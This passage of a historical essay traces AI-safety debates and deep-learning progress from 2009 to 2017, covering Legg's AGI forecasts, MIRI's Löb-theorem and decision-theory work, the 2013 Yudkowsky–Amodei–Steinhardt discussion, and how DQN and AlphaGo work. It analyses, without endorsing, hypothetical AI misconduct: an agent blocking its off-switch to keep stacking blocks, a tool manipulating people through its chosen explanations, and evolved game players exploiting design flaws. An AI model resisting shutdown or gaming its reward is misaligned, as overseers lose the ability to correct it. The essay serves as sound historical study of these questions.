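Carl Shulman, who wrote papers on AI risk for the Singularity Institute, asked whether most people with similar ability and knowledge would give such tightly clustered predictions. If not, Shulman argued, Legg needed to explain why they had reached different conclusions before he could be 90% sure. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, although he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample.

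Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg wrote, and added that cognitive science usually seemed speculative to him, "almost like philosophy".

Shulman had the stronger argument. People who study neuroscience in order to build AGI soon are likely to believe already that it can happen soon, so their agreement is weak evidence. Legg's reasons supported AGI in the 2020s as a serious possibility, but they hardly justified giving at least 90% probability to an eighteen-year window.

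### The Halloween scenario

Two months before the post, on 31 October 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described its last slide. By the early 2020s, Legg expected, desktop computers would do 10¹⁵ operations a second, deep belief networks would be powerful, and researchers would understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well. Many groups would be building brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and move their programs to supercomputers a thousand times faster, and a superhuman machine might suddenly appear while there was still "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

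Legg also described a program called MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by using only a limited family of models and sampling possible futures at random. It contains no neural network. It had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple version of Pac-Man without being given the rules, and its makers were starting to teach it draughts. One of them, David Silver, later led DeepMind's work on Go.

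In 2011 Legg answered questions about AI risk that the blogger Alexander Kruel was emailing to experts. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching the human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He expected the people who built a human-level machine would probably scale it up well beyond that level themselves, before it began improving itself. He wanted much more money for reducing the risk, but worried that if mainstream researchers took it seriously only late, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

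Kruel also asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work, and abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until they did. A reader replied that people can study a space of designs and check that it is safe without building anything. That is possible if they know which designs to study, but in 2011 Legg and the Singularity Institute's researchers expected different ones.

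### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

The Singularity Institute held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, where people who wanted to build learning machines gave talks. At the 2009 meeting Schmidhuber explained his theory of curiosity, in which an agent earns a reward whenever it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed. The agent soon stops earning rewards from random noise, because noise has no shorter description, and from anything it already describes well, so it looks for things it can learn but has not learned yet. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, proposed a middle way between ignoring the brain and copying it cell by cell, in which researchers would find out what algorithms the brain uses and combine them with machine learning.

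Hassabis and Legg, who had met at the Gatsby unit, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, a major donor to the Singularity Institute, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Yudkowsky therefore helped a company get funding to build AGI by the methods he thought least safe. DeepMind was also unusual in saying openly that it aimed to build AGI. Legg had written in 2009 that most AGI researchers he knew never mentioned AGI in their papers because they feared other academics would call them cranks.

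Legg had told Kruel that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a really wide range of games from screen images and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's first famous system, which learned to play Atari games, did the first of these a few years later.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong from about 2010, made the case for brain-like AI to Yudkowsky's readers, most fully in "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" (2015). He favoured the view that the genes specify a fairly simple learning system and a few built-in drives, and that nearly everything else comes from experience. The alternative view was that evolution built many specialised circuits for particular jobs. Much of his evidence resembled Bostrom's in 1998, including the ferret experiments, but Cannell could add that deep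 networks trained on photographs had developed detectors like those in the visual cortex.

If Cannell was right, Yudkowsky's 2002 argument from the brain's many distinct areas is much weaker, because a single learning process could have produced their different skills. The first AGIs would also probably learn as people do and pick up much of human culture, so their minds might be less alien than Yudkowsky expected. The evidence for general learning in the cortex is fairly strong. The conclusion about safety is weaker, because what a learner comes to want depends on its built-in drives as well as its education, and nobody had worked out how human drives operate.

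### How Legg's forecasts have done

On 31 December 2011 Legg left his predicted dates for AGI unchanged, but added that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within the next eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer doing about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 | The fastest did 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in November 2020, and one passed 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
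| Desktop computers doing 10¹⁵ by the early 2020s | The best consumer graphics card of 2022 did about 8 × 10¹³ |
| Learned models filling the cortex's role by about 2019 | Learned models did well at vision, speech and text, mostly in separate systems |
| Proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | No single system had all the abilities |
| No practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s | Correct |
| AGI most likely in 2025 | By Legg's own account, it had not arrived by September 2026 |

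Gwern Branwen, who later wrote about who had foreseen deep learning, recorded the supercomputer forecast on a prediction website at the time. The forecast proved about two years too early. Legg's figure of 10²⁰ operations per second looks out of reach on the LINPACK benchmark before 2030, but training a neural network needs much less precise arithmetic. At that lower precision, single clusters of 100,000 AI chips reached about 10²⁰ in 2024.

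The proto-AGI forecast missed narrowly. In 2019, separate networks could recognise images and speech, write passable paragraphs and control a robot hand. DeepMind's Gato, in 2022, used one network to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It couldn't process sound and wasn't good at unfamiliar problems. One LessWrong reader thought somebody could have built such a system in 2019 if anyone had tried hard.

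Legg was right that learning systems would reach human-level AI first, if today's progress counts as reaching it, and right that computing power would matter more than most people thought. He was wrong about much of the method. The Toronto network of 2012 learned by ordinary backpropagation from labelled photographs, without the layer-by-layer training of deep belief networks. Language models draw little on the neuroscience of 2009. Reinforcement learning, the brain mechanism that excited him most, is usually applied after a model has learned from a huge amount of text. His general description has held up better than his list of candidate methods. He wanted models that learn several levels of abstraction and predict what comes next, which is roughly what language models do.

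By 2023 Legg explained his forecast mainly by scale. In IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, he says that growing computing power and data gave people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. He says the "first unlocking step" would be training on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He still used the brain to describe what was missing. EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) quotes him saying that models learn at once from the text in front of them, and slowly from trillions of words in training, but "miss something in the middle". People fill that gap with episodic memory, which stores single experiences. In April 2026 Hassabis still named memory and continual learning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

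Legg's range was wider when he answered Kruel than it had been in 2009. Assuming no disaster intervened, he put a 10% chance on AGI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That left 20% outside a 32-year range, compared with 10% outside an 18-year range in 2009. His central date barely moved. In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His 2009 phrase, "roughly human level AGI", could mean either minimal or full AGI.

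Keeping the same date for so long made Legg's forecast bolder. In 2011 he described it as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail towards later dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. This curve gives AGI roughly a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, but each year that passes without AGI removes part of that probability. Someone who had kept the curve and only ruled out the years that had passed would have put the chance at about 30% at the end of 2025, when Legg put it at 50%. He must have thought recent progress made up the difference.

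In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he raised his estimate, to 65% according to Inc. Russia, which connects the change with a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the most striking of these results, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge developed with Anthropic's Claude and released on 20 November.

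A proof like that is only indirect evidence about minimal AGI, which depends on reliably doing what ordinary people can do. The DeepMind Institute, where Legg is a director, conceded in its September launch essay that current systems still failed at some basic tasks (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

Legg now describes the arrival of AGI less dramatically than he did on Halloween in 2009. In June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, wrote that AI progress might keep accelerating, but might be better described as a series of transformative changes than as one sudden step.

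## 2005 to 2014: how these assumptions shaped the research that was done

Legg distrusted abstract work on AI safety done before people knew how the machine would work, but the Singularity Institute had already settled on part of the answer. As in *Creating Friendly AI*, it had in mind a machine that people design and that keeps its goals while rewriting its own code, preferably with a proof that it will. These assumptions raise mathematical questions long before anyone writes a program.

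For years the institute did little work on them. Yudkowsky spent a year on the mathematics with a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, but he spent longer writing essays, and the rest of the staff worked on strategy, community-building and teaching people to think clearly. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become director in 2011, moved the institute's focus to technical research at the beginning of 2013, the year it became MIRI.

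### Questions for a machine that rewrites itself

Some of the questions are about decisions, such as what a machine should do when it deals with a program that has read its code and can predict its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, a player can take only a closed box or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the player to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000. But the contents are already fixed when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

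An agent that reasons in the second way would rewrite itself to take only the closed box if it heard about the game early enough. Yudkowsky therefore looked for a way of making decisions that a self-improving agent would keep.

Other questions are about probability. Ordinary probability theory gives a probability of 1 to anything that follows from what a reasoner already knows, and the trillionth digit of pi follows from the axioms of arithmetic. A machine that hasn't calculated the digit should give each possible value a probability of about 10%, but nobody had a satisfactory general theory of how to assign such probabilities. A machine trying to predict a cleverer program has the same difficulty, because the program's output follows from its code.

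### Why a program cannot vouch for its equal

In 2013 the institute's showpiece was the question of whether a machine can trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Suppose that a program controls the floodgate of a dam. It opens the gate only when it has proved, from a fixed list of axioms, that opening is safe for the village below. It is considering a faster replacement with the same rule and the same axioms, and it will hand over the gate only if it can prove that this is safe too. It might reason as follows:

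1. The new program will open the gate only if it has found a proof that opening is safe.
2. So if the new program opens the gate, the axioms prove that opening is safe.
3. If the axioms prove that opening is safe, then opening is safe.

The old program cannot prove step 3, even though it already relies on the same axioms. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system able to do arithmetic and to reason about its own proofs can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P" only when it can already prove P.

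The argument is short. Let P be "opening is safe", and suppose that the system has proved "if P is provable, then P".

- Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P".
- Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, that gives P. So the system can prove "if L is provable, then P is provable".
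- Combining this with the starting assumption gives "if L is provable, then P".
- That sentence is L, so the system has just proved L.
- It can therefore prove that L is provable, and L then gives it P.

The old program can take step 3 only for days on which it has itself worked out that opening the gate is safe, and on those days a faster successor adds little. If engineers gave it axioms stating that everything provable from those axioms is true, it could prove anything, including that the gate is safe to open on the worst day of a flood. The same argument applies to programs that do not control floodgates.

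A list of axioms can, however, be used to prove that a weaker list is sound. Call ordinary arithmetic level 0. Level 1 adds the assumption that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. A program at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, and so on down to level 0, where a program cannot approve any successor. The AI that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had imagined, which makes a million changes to its own code, would have to start at level one million, and its axioms would become weaker with every change.

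Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, had developed another approach since a workshop in November 2012. His system assigns probabilities to statements, and it can describe its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. Yudkowsky was intrigued by the idea that the paradox comes from demanding infinite precision.

Löb's theorem doesn't stop people from accepting one another's proofs, because they don't insist on first proving that their mathematics is sound. It is a serious obstacle only for a machine that must prove its successor safe. A neural network trained on examples doesn't work by constructing proofs, so the problem doesn't arise for it in this form.

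Yudkowsky himself said, in a strategy discussion on 27 October 2013 of which MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript, that the obstacle might never arise in a working theory of AI. He valued it as one of the very few problems he had that were crisp enough for other people to work on. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, said he had heard Yudkowsky call it "not a big obstacle" several times and had always taken him to mean a small one.

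### A safe design or the quickest one

Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, expected the easiest and fastest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He said at the same meeting that engineers who thought about safety from the beginning would choose a very different architecture, and he compared the safe kind to autopilot software. Although he thought machine learning would probably reach AGI first, he put MIRI's effort into a different approach because he thought it was safer.

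His other reasons were that nobody else was doing the work, that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy papers did, and that academics took technical work more seriously. Yudkowsky's reason had more to do with how an AGI would be designed. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AGI project that was about to finish. He argued that a project that starts with a Friendly architecture will find parts of it where any method will do, but one that starts with whatever works probably can't add that architecture later. This was the same point he had made in 2006, that Friendly AI is not a module, and he now used it to justify a research programme.

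Muehlhauser had argued for transparent systems that August in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). Testing a system from the outside can give some confidence in it, but people have further ways to check it if they can also see how it works. Unfortunately, he wrote, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. He quoted engineers who distrusted even very accurate neural networks because nobody could prove that they would do well on every possible input. Logical systems offered more assurance, and engineers had formally verified chip designs and software for pacemakers, railways and the cores of operating systems.

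He acknowledged that engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of CICS, a piece of IBM software often cited as a triumph of those methods. He also doubted that logic-based programs stay readable as they grow. A program with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he didn't know whether that would hold with 100,000 of each, since people can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something.

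Muehlhauser recommended investing heavily in transparent methods and investing in making opaque methods more transparent. MIRI's mathematical work was closer to the first recommendation, and following the second would have meant working on neural networks.

### Amodei on networks and goals

The other guests at the October meeting were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford and later a founder of Anthropic. MIRI paraphrased the speakers in parts of the transcript.

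Amodei granted that nobody building perception systems was thinking about safety, and that "you can't understand internally exactly what the system is doing". He doubted that this made an AI containing such a system dangerous. He thought a clever AI could learn the limits of its own vision module, and he asked at what level of processing anyone needed to worry about overall goals. He imagined that within ten or twenty years Google would sell a vision system about as good as the human cortex, and asked whether Yudkowsky would put it into a Friendly AI.

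Yudkowsky said he would basically accept a neural network as a vision module if people understood the learning algorithm and the module only supplied beliefs about the world. He worried about methods that produce behaviour directly, such as trying thousands of policies in simulation and keeping whichever worked best, and he worried most if the behaviour included rewriting the AI's own code. This objection was narrower than the one in his 2006 chapter.

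Yudkowsky was poorly informed about the progress of neural networks. A year after the Toronto group's victory, he asked, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky replied that deep belief networks were different, because researchers now looked at which categories the middle units formed instead of celebrating their own ignorance. Steinhardt agreed that people were by then happy to have theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Over the next decade, networks grew much faster than researchers' ability to interpret them.

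The main disagreement was about goals. Yudkowsky gave his example of an AI that makes people smile and later fills the universe with smiley faces, which Amodei called "a very strangely written AI". Amodei argued that it would need a detailed model of what makes people happy to make them smile in the first place, and asked why its programmers would then give it such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers wouldn't know its goal, only that it had produced happiness the last 10,000 times they looked.

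Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs would fail because of false beliefs before they could do much harm, so being safe and working properly might go together. Yudkowsky replied that an AI must work to be safe, but can work without being safe. He argued that an AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, and its healthy parts can find the error, which he summed up as "Reality bites back." But if someone changes 10% of its goals, no prediction fails, and the other 90% give it no way to detect that anything is wrong.

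This is a better argument than the smiley example alone, and it applies fully to trained networks. Training can correct a network's behaviour, but it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour, as with Yudkowsky's two rules for sorting smiles.

In MIRI's summary of the disagreements (2014), Amodei and Steinhardt held that examining the inside of a question-answering AI should not be too hard. Yudkowsky thought that programs often start out opaque and become partly transparent only later. He said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he expected. Amodei called this the linchpin of the whole debate.

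### Karnofsky and tools

Karnofsky (2012) had already published the best-known outside criticism of the institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained to LessWrong readers why GiveWell would not recommend a donation. He complained of weak organisation, citing a theft of $118,803 in a year when the budget was $541,080, but his main objections were to the research.

He thought that switching on an all-powerful AI with a supposedly Friendly goal would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. Complicated plans usually fail without feedback, he argued, and this one allowed no experiments. He thought it would be safer to build a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then drive the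 route. In almost all existing software, the programmers can choose to display the result instead of acting on it. A general AI in "tool mode" could explain its reasoning to people, and could help them with Friendliness so effectively that earlier theory would be worthless.

Yudkowsky replied that explaining a tool's recommendations is as hard as the rest of the problem. Deep Blue's actual reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, nobody can tell by looking at it how the protein will fold. Programmers might tell the tool to prefer plans that people understand and accept, but a program that chooses explanations for their effect on the listener is already steering people. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon,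 and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described how tools become agents in ordinary office work. He writes a script that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. Companies have since done the same with language models. This is evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would stay tools, though a tool could still be safer than an agent for as long as it remains a tool.

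Karnofsky also asked the institute what kind of AI would let people write its goals explicitly by hand but not let them replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. He could think of AIs without a tool mode, such as a black-box copy of a human brain, but Friendliness theory wouldn't help with those either. The institute never had a very good answer, because its theory was for machines that people could design in detail. But Karnofsky had also assumed a machine whose reasoning people could follow. His tool was to give "transparent views" of its reasoning, which a neural network that answers questions doesn't automatically provide.

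He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He noted that programmers often judge how intelligent a program is by how helpful it is, so good behaviour might be "baked in" to any AI that worked.

Steinhardt, who worked in machine learning, thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions. Yudkowsky replied that he was critical of existing formal systems himself, and that logic was a poor way to describe the outside world. He wanted to use probabilities to describe the world, and to prove things about the machine's own reasoning. But he did not believe that any amount of statistical testing could make a superintelligence even 90% likely to behave, because it would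 face circumstances unlike any in the tests.

Steinhardt also thought that MIRI was presenting its ideas in a way that made it hard for other researchers to take them in. In notes that MIRI (2014) published from a later conversation, he says he would begin the argument with badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted something similar, but that some people weren't excited by it.

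### What hardly anyone studied

Yudkowsky's objection to testing concerned how learning systems generalise. If a policy succeeds 10,000 times in simulation and then runs once in the real world, that run doesn't come from the same distribution as the tests. His example was the human brain, which evolution tested on millions of people in one environment and which now has to work in another, where there is high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt thought that any system so fragile would fail long before it became powerful. Experiments on trained networks could have given them evidence to argue from, but MIRI didn't run any, and the people who did experiment on networks mostly wanted higher scores on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

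Steinhardt described programs that learn goals from people by watching an expert drive and inferring what the driver cares about, for instance that smooth road is good, slippery road is bad and leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky hadn't heard of this method. He pointed out that its designers had already sorted the roads into types, and said he would be very impressed if the program came up with the concept of slipperiness by itself. This was a fair criticism of the method as it stood, and also a reason to work on it with systems that learn their own concepts, as deep networks do. When Steinhardt said there was a real incentive to solve the general problem, Yudkowsky asked, "Great! Who's working on it?" Steinhardt didn't know of anyone.

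Yudkowsky expected choosing an AI's goals to be about 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI rigorously enough that the goals survived its self-improvement. Steinhardt was much more excited about choosing goals than about Löb's theorem. By the end of the meeting they were trying to state the problem of choosing goals in MIRI's style. Yudkowsky asked how a machine with unlimited computing power could learn what a species wants by studying its members' brains, without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains.

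In his post on transparency, Muehlhauser mentioned methods for extracting rules from neural networks, which he called "still fairly primitive". He also mentioned finding the input that most activates a particular unit, which gives some idea of what the unit detects. Computer vision researchers were beginning to take such techniques further, but hardly anyone worried about superintelligence was helping them.

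MIRI could have done little of this work before 2012, when networks were small and few people could train large ones. It also had only a handful of people, whose strengths were in mathematics and philosophy, and Steinhardt remarked that Yudkowsky had spent no time learning to implement machine-learning algorithms. These are good reasons for MIRI not to have done the work itself, but they don't explain why it was trying to recruit mathematicians rather than machine-learning researchers, which Karnofsky complained about at the meeting.

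### Mathematics for any machine

MIRI argued in its defence that its mathematics did not depend on how the AI was built. Yudkowsky compared the work to asking what a perfect theorem-prover would do with infinite computing power before trying to build a practical one. By this reasoning, if nobody can say what a safe AI would do even with unlimited resources, faster computers or better training won't help, because nobody knows what to approximate. He also told Karnofsky that a tool AI and an agent AI would need much the same mathematics, and that a specialist in one could work on the other.

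The shutdown problem is the best example in Yudkowsky's favour. He asked for an agent that pursues a goal, such as building the tallest possible stack of red blocks, but has no reason to stop people from switching it off, and that keeps this property when it rewrites itself. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks a signal every thousand steps and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent could still put a hand in front of the button, because it can't stack blocks once it is off. The difficulty comes from pursuing a goal, so a neural network that pursued one would have the same problem.

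The successor-trust problem fits the defence less well, because it concerns machines that act on proofs. To apply MIRI's mathematics to machine learning, Yudkowsky also had to claim, as he did at the meeting, that an AI might start out as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like beliefs and a utility function (a single measure of how good each outcome is). Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-improvement pushes machines that way. Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed.

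Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein gathered the problems into a technical agenda for MIRI at the end of 2014. It covered decision theory, logical uncertainty, how a system could trust its successors, and how to build machines that accept correction. MIRI did not publish an agenda for machine-learning systems until 2016.

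## 2013 to 2017: reactions to learning systems that mastered Atari games and Go

In October 2013 Yudkowsky asked a machine-learning researcher whether neural networks had lost. Two months later DeepMind published a network that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and in October 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version without having trained on any human games.

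Yudkowsky later admitted that he had not expected such fast progress. He still thought it supported his side of an earlier debate with Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance through a few deep insights or the slow accumulation of knowledge.

### How a network learned Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, joined a deep network to Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan, later Legg's supervisor, had described in 1992. For every action it could take now, a Q-learner estimates how much reward it will collect if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. Rewards that come later count for less. It corrects each estimate one step later, by comparing it with a target:

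target = reward now + discount × best estimate on the next screen

Suppose the network estimates that moving a paddle left is worth 2.0. It moves left and breaks a brick for 1 point, and it estimates that the best action on the next screen is worth 2.5. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. The first estimate was 1.25 too low, so backpropagation adjusts the weights to raise it. Legg had admired much the same correction in dopamine neurons.

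DeepMind called the system DQN, for deep Q-network. It works like this:

1. The network receives the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. Nobody tells it the rules or which shapes are enemies.
2. Two layers look for small patterns in the picture, a third combines them, and the output layer gives one estimate for each possible action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game).
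3. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To discover new moves it sometimes acts at random, all the time at first and a tenth of the time after a million frames.
4. It stores every step (screen, action, reward, next screen) in a memory that holds the latest million.
5. It keeps drawing 32 stored steps at random, calculating a target for each and adjusting the weights.

Without random draws from memory, a network that currently favours moving left would train mostly on screens from the left side, which could lock in the preference or make it swing wildly. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance got much worse when the researchers switched the memory off.

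There were good reasons to doubt that any of this would work. The Toronto network had learned from labels supplied by people, but a Q-learner is trained partly on its own estimates, and researchers had shown in the 1990s that combining Q-learning with neural networks could make those estimates diverge. About twenty years earlier, a network called TD-Gammon had taught itself to beat the best human backgammon players. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and draughts went badly, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a player to explore.

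The 2013 paper covers seven games. The last column of the table below follows the scale DeepMind used in 2015, on which random play scores 0% and the human player scores 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
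| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues call the human an expert, but the human's scores are the median after about two hours of playing each game. The network did worst in games that require following a plan over a long time. Most impressively, the researchers used the same design and settings for every game, with one exception. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so for that game it looked at every third.

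The *Nature* version of the DQN paper, published in February 2015, covered 49 games. DQN beat the earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29. It made essentially no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring at all. DQN met only half of the test Legg had set in 2011, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game and nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

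### Reward in a real system

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about machines that learn from reward before any impressive example existed. DQN was such an example, though it was small, with about 680,000 weights compared with 60 million in the Toronto network.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky was willing to accept a neural network as a vision module, but he worried about methods that produce behaviour directly. DQN has no separate vision module. A single network computes the value of each action from pixels, and nobody can identify a boundary within it between perception and the evaluation of actions.

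The Atari network's designers could see a little of what it had learned. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the network's estimate of its future score jumps when an enemy appears at the edge of the screen, peaks as the torpedo is about to hit, and falls back once the enemy is gone. This shows that the network had connected enemies with points, but not how it recognised them.

The training reward also differed slightly from the score. Because scores vary so much between games, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. A target worth 200 points therefore earned the network the same reward as one worth 10, and they acknowledged that this could hurt its play. This is a simple, low-stakes case of engineers rewarding something a little different from what they wanted because it made training easier.

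Other researchers had used a rival method, evolving networks to play Atari games somewhat as de Garis had bred circuits in Kyoto. Some of the evolved players found and exploited design flaws in the games because they trained repeatedly on sequences that played out identically every time. Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that evolved code may do something besides its intended task. These players did so, although the researchers could see that they had.

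### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are around 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. No computer can search every sequence in either game. Chess programs look some way ahead and score the resulting position with a formula, but nobody had found a good formula for Go.

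Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described a program that learned its judgement from examples and used it to guide a search. AlphaGo has two main networks:

- The policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It learned from 30 million positions that people had played on an internet server, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, when the best earlier system managed 44%. A copy of it then played against older versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in over 80% of games, and without looking ahead at all it won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.
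- The value network takes a position and predicts who will win. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the ones it had seen. They fixed this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each.

AlphaGo combines them in a search that repeatedly simulates possible continuations and keeps a running average of how well each move has turned out. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest sum of that average and a bonus. The bonus is larger if the policy network gives the move a higher probability, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

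In a simplified version, the bonus is the policy network's probability divided by one more than the number of tries. The policy network gives move A 60% and move B 10%. The search has tried A nine times with an average result of 0.50, and B once with a result of 0.55. A scores 0.50 + 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.56 and B scores 0.55 + 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.60, so the search tries B next. If B's average falls to 0.45 after four tries in total, B scores 0.45 + 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.47 and the search goes back to A. The program can therefore find a good move that the policy network undervalued while spending little time on bad ones.

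AlphaGo's search scores each new position by averaging two numbers. One is the value network's estimate. The other is the result of playing out the game with a cruder policy, which chooses a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

In AlphaGo's search, the policy network trained to imitate people did better than the stronger version trained further by playing itself. Silver and colleagues presume this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger version had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

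AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. People in the field had thought a win like that was at least ten years away.

Yudkowsky had complained in 2008 that people treated logic and neural networks as the only two kinds of AI. AlphaGo would have supported his point, since it combines an ordinary search algorithm, which people wrote and can follow, with neural networks whose judgements people cannot follow. The researchers could display AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning for each move and its predicted continuation, but they could not tell from the search why the value network rated a position highly.

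### January 2016

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in late January 2016. In a LessWrong thread, *[Link] AlphaGo*, a reader asked how big a deal it was. Someone replied, "Eliezer thinks it's a big deal," and linked to Yudkowsky's comments.

Yudkowsky argued that the result made human intelligence look less complicated than people supposed, and that existing methods were touching something "foundational" about it. This was a considerable change from 2002, when he argued that the mind is made of many specialised parts. He had not decided that deep learning in particular would be the last step to AGI.

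The first reply was that his argument "proves too much". The commenter said people could have argued the same thing when programs beat the best draughts and chess players, since chess players use the same brain tissue as Go players. At that time, according to the commenter, people thought the foundation of intelligence was searching through huge numbers of combinations. The commenter thought AlphaGo had succeeded on the kind of problem that networks were already known to suit, and listed things networks could not do, such as learning from a single example, learning from vague feedback, and coping with a changing world.

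Another reader took the opposite view, arguing that the visual cortex is built from the same circuitry as the rest of the cortex, so a method that had gone from superhuman vision to superhuman Go was probably close to superhuman performance at everything. Someone objected that a laptop runs a spreadsheet and a video game on the same circuitry, but the two programs aren't alike. The reader accepted the comparison and thought it helped his case, because it was a major discovery that the cortex is general-purpose hardware.

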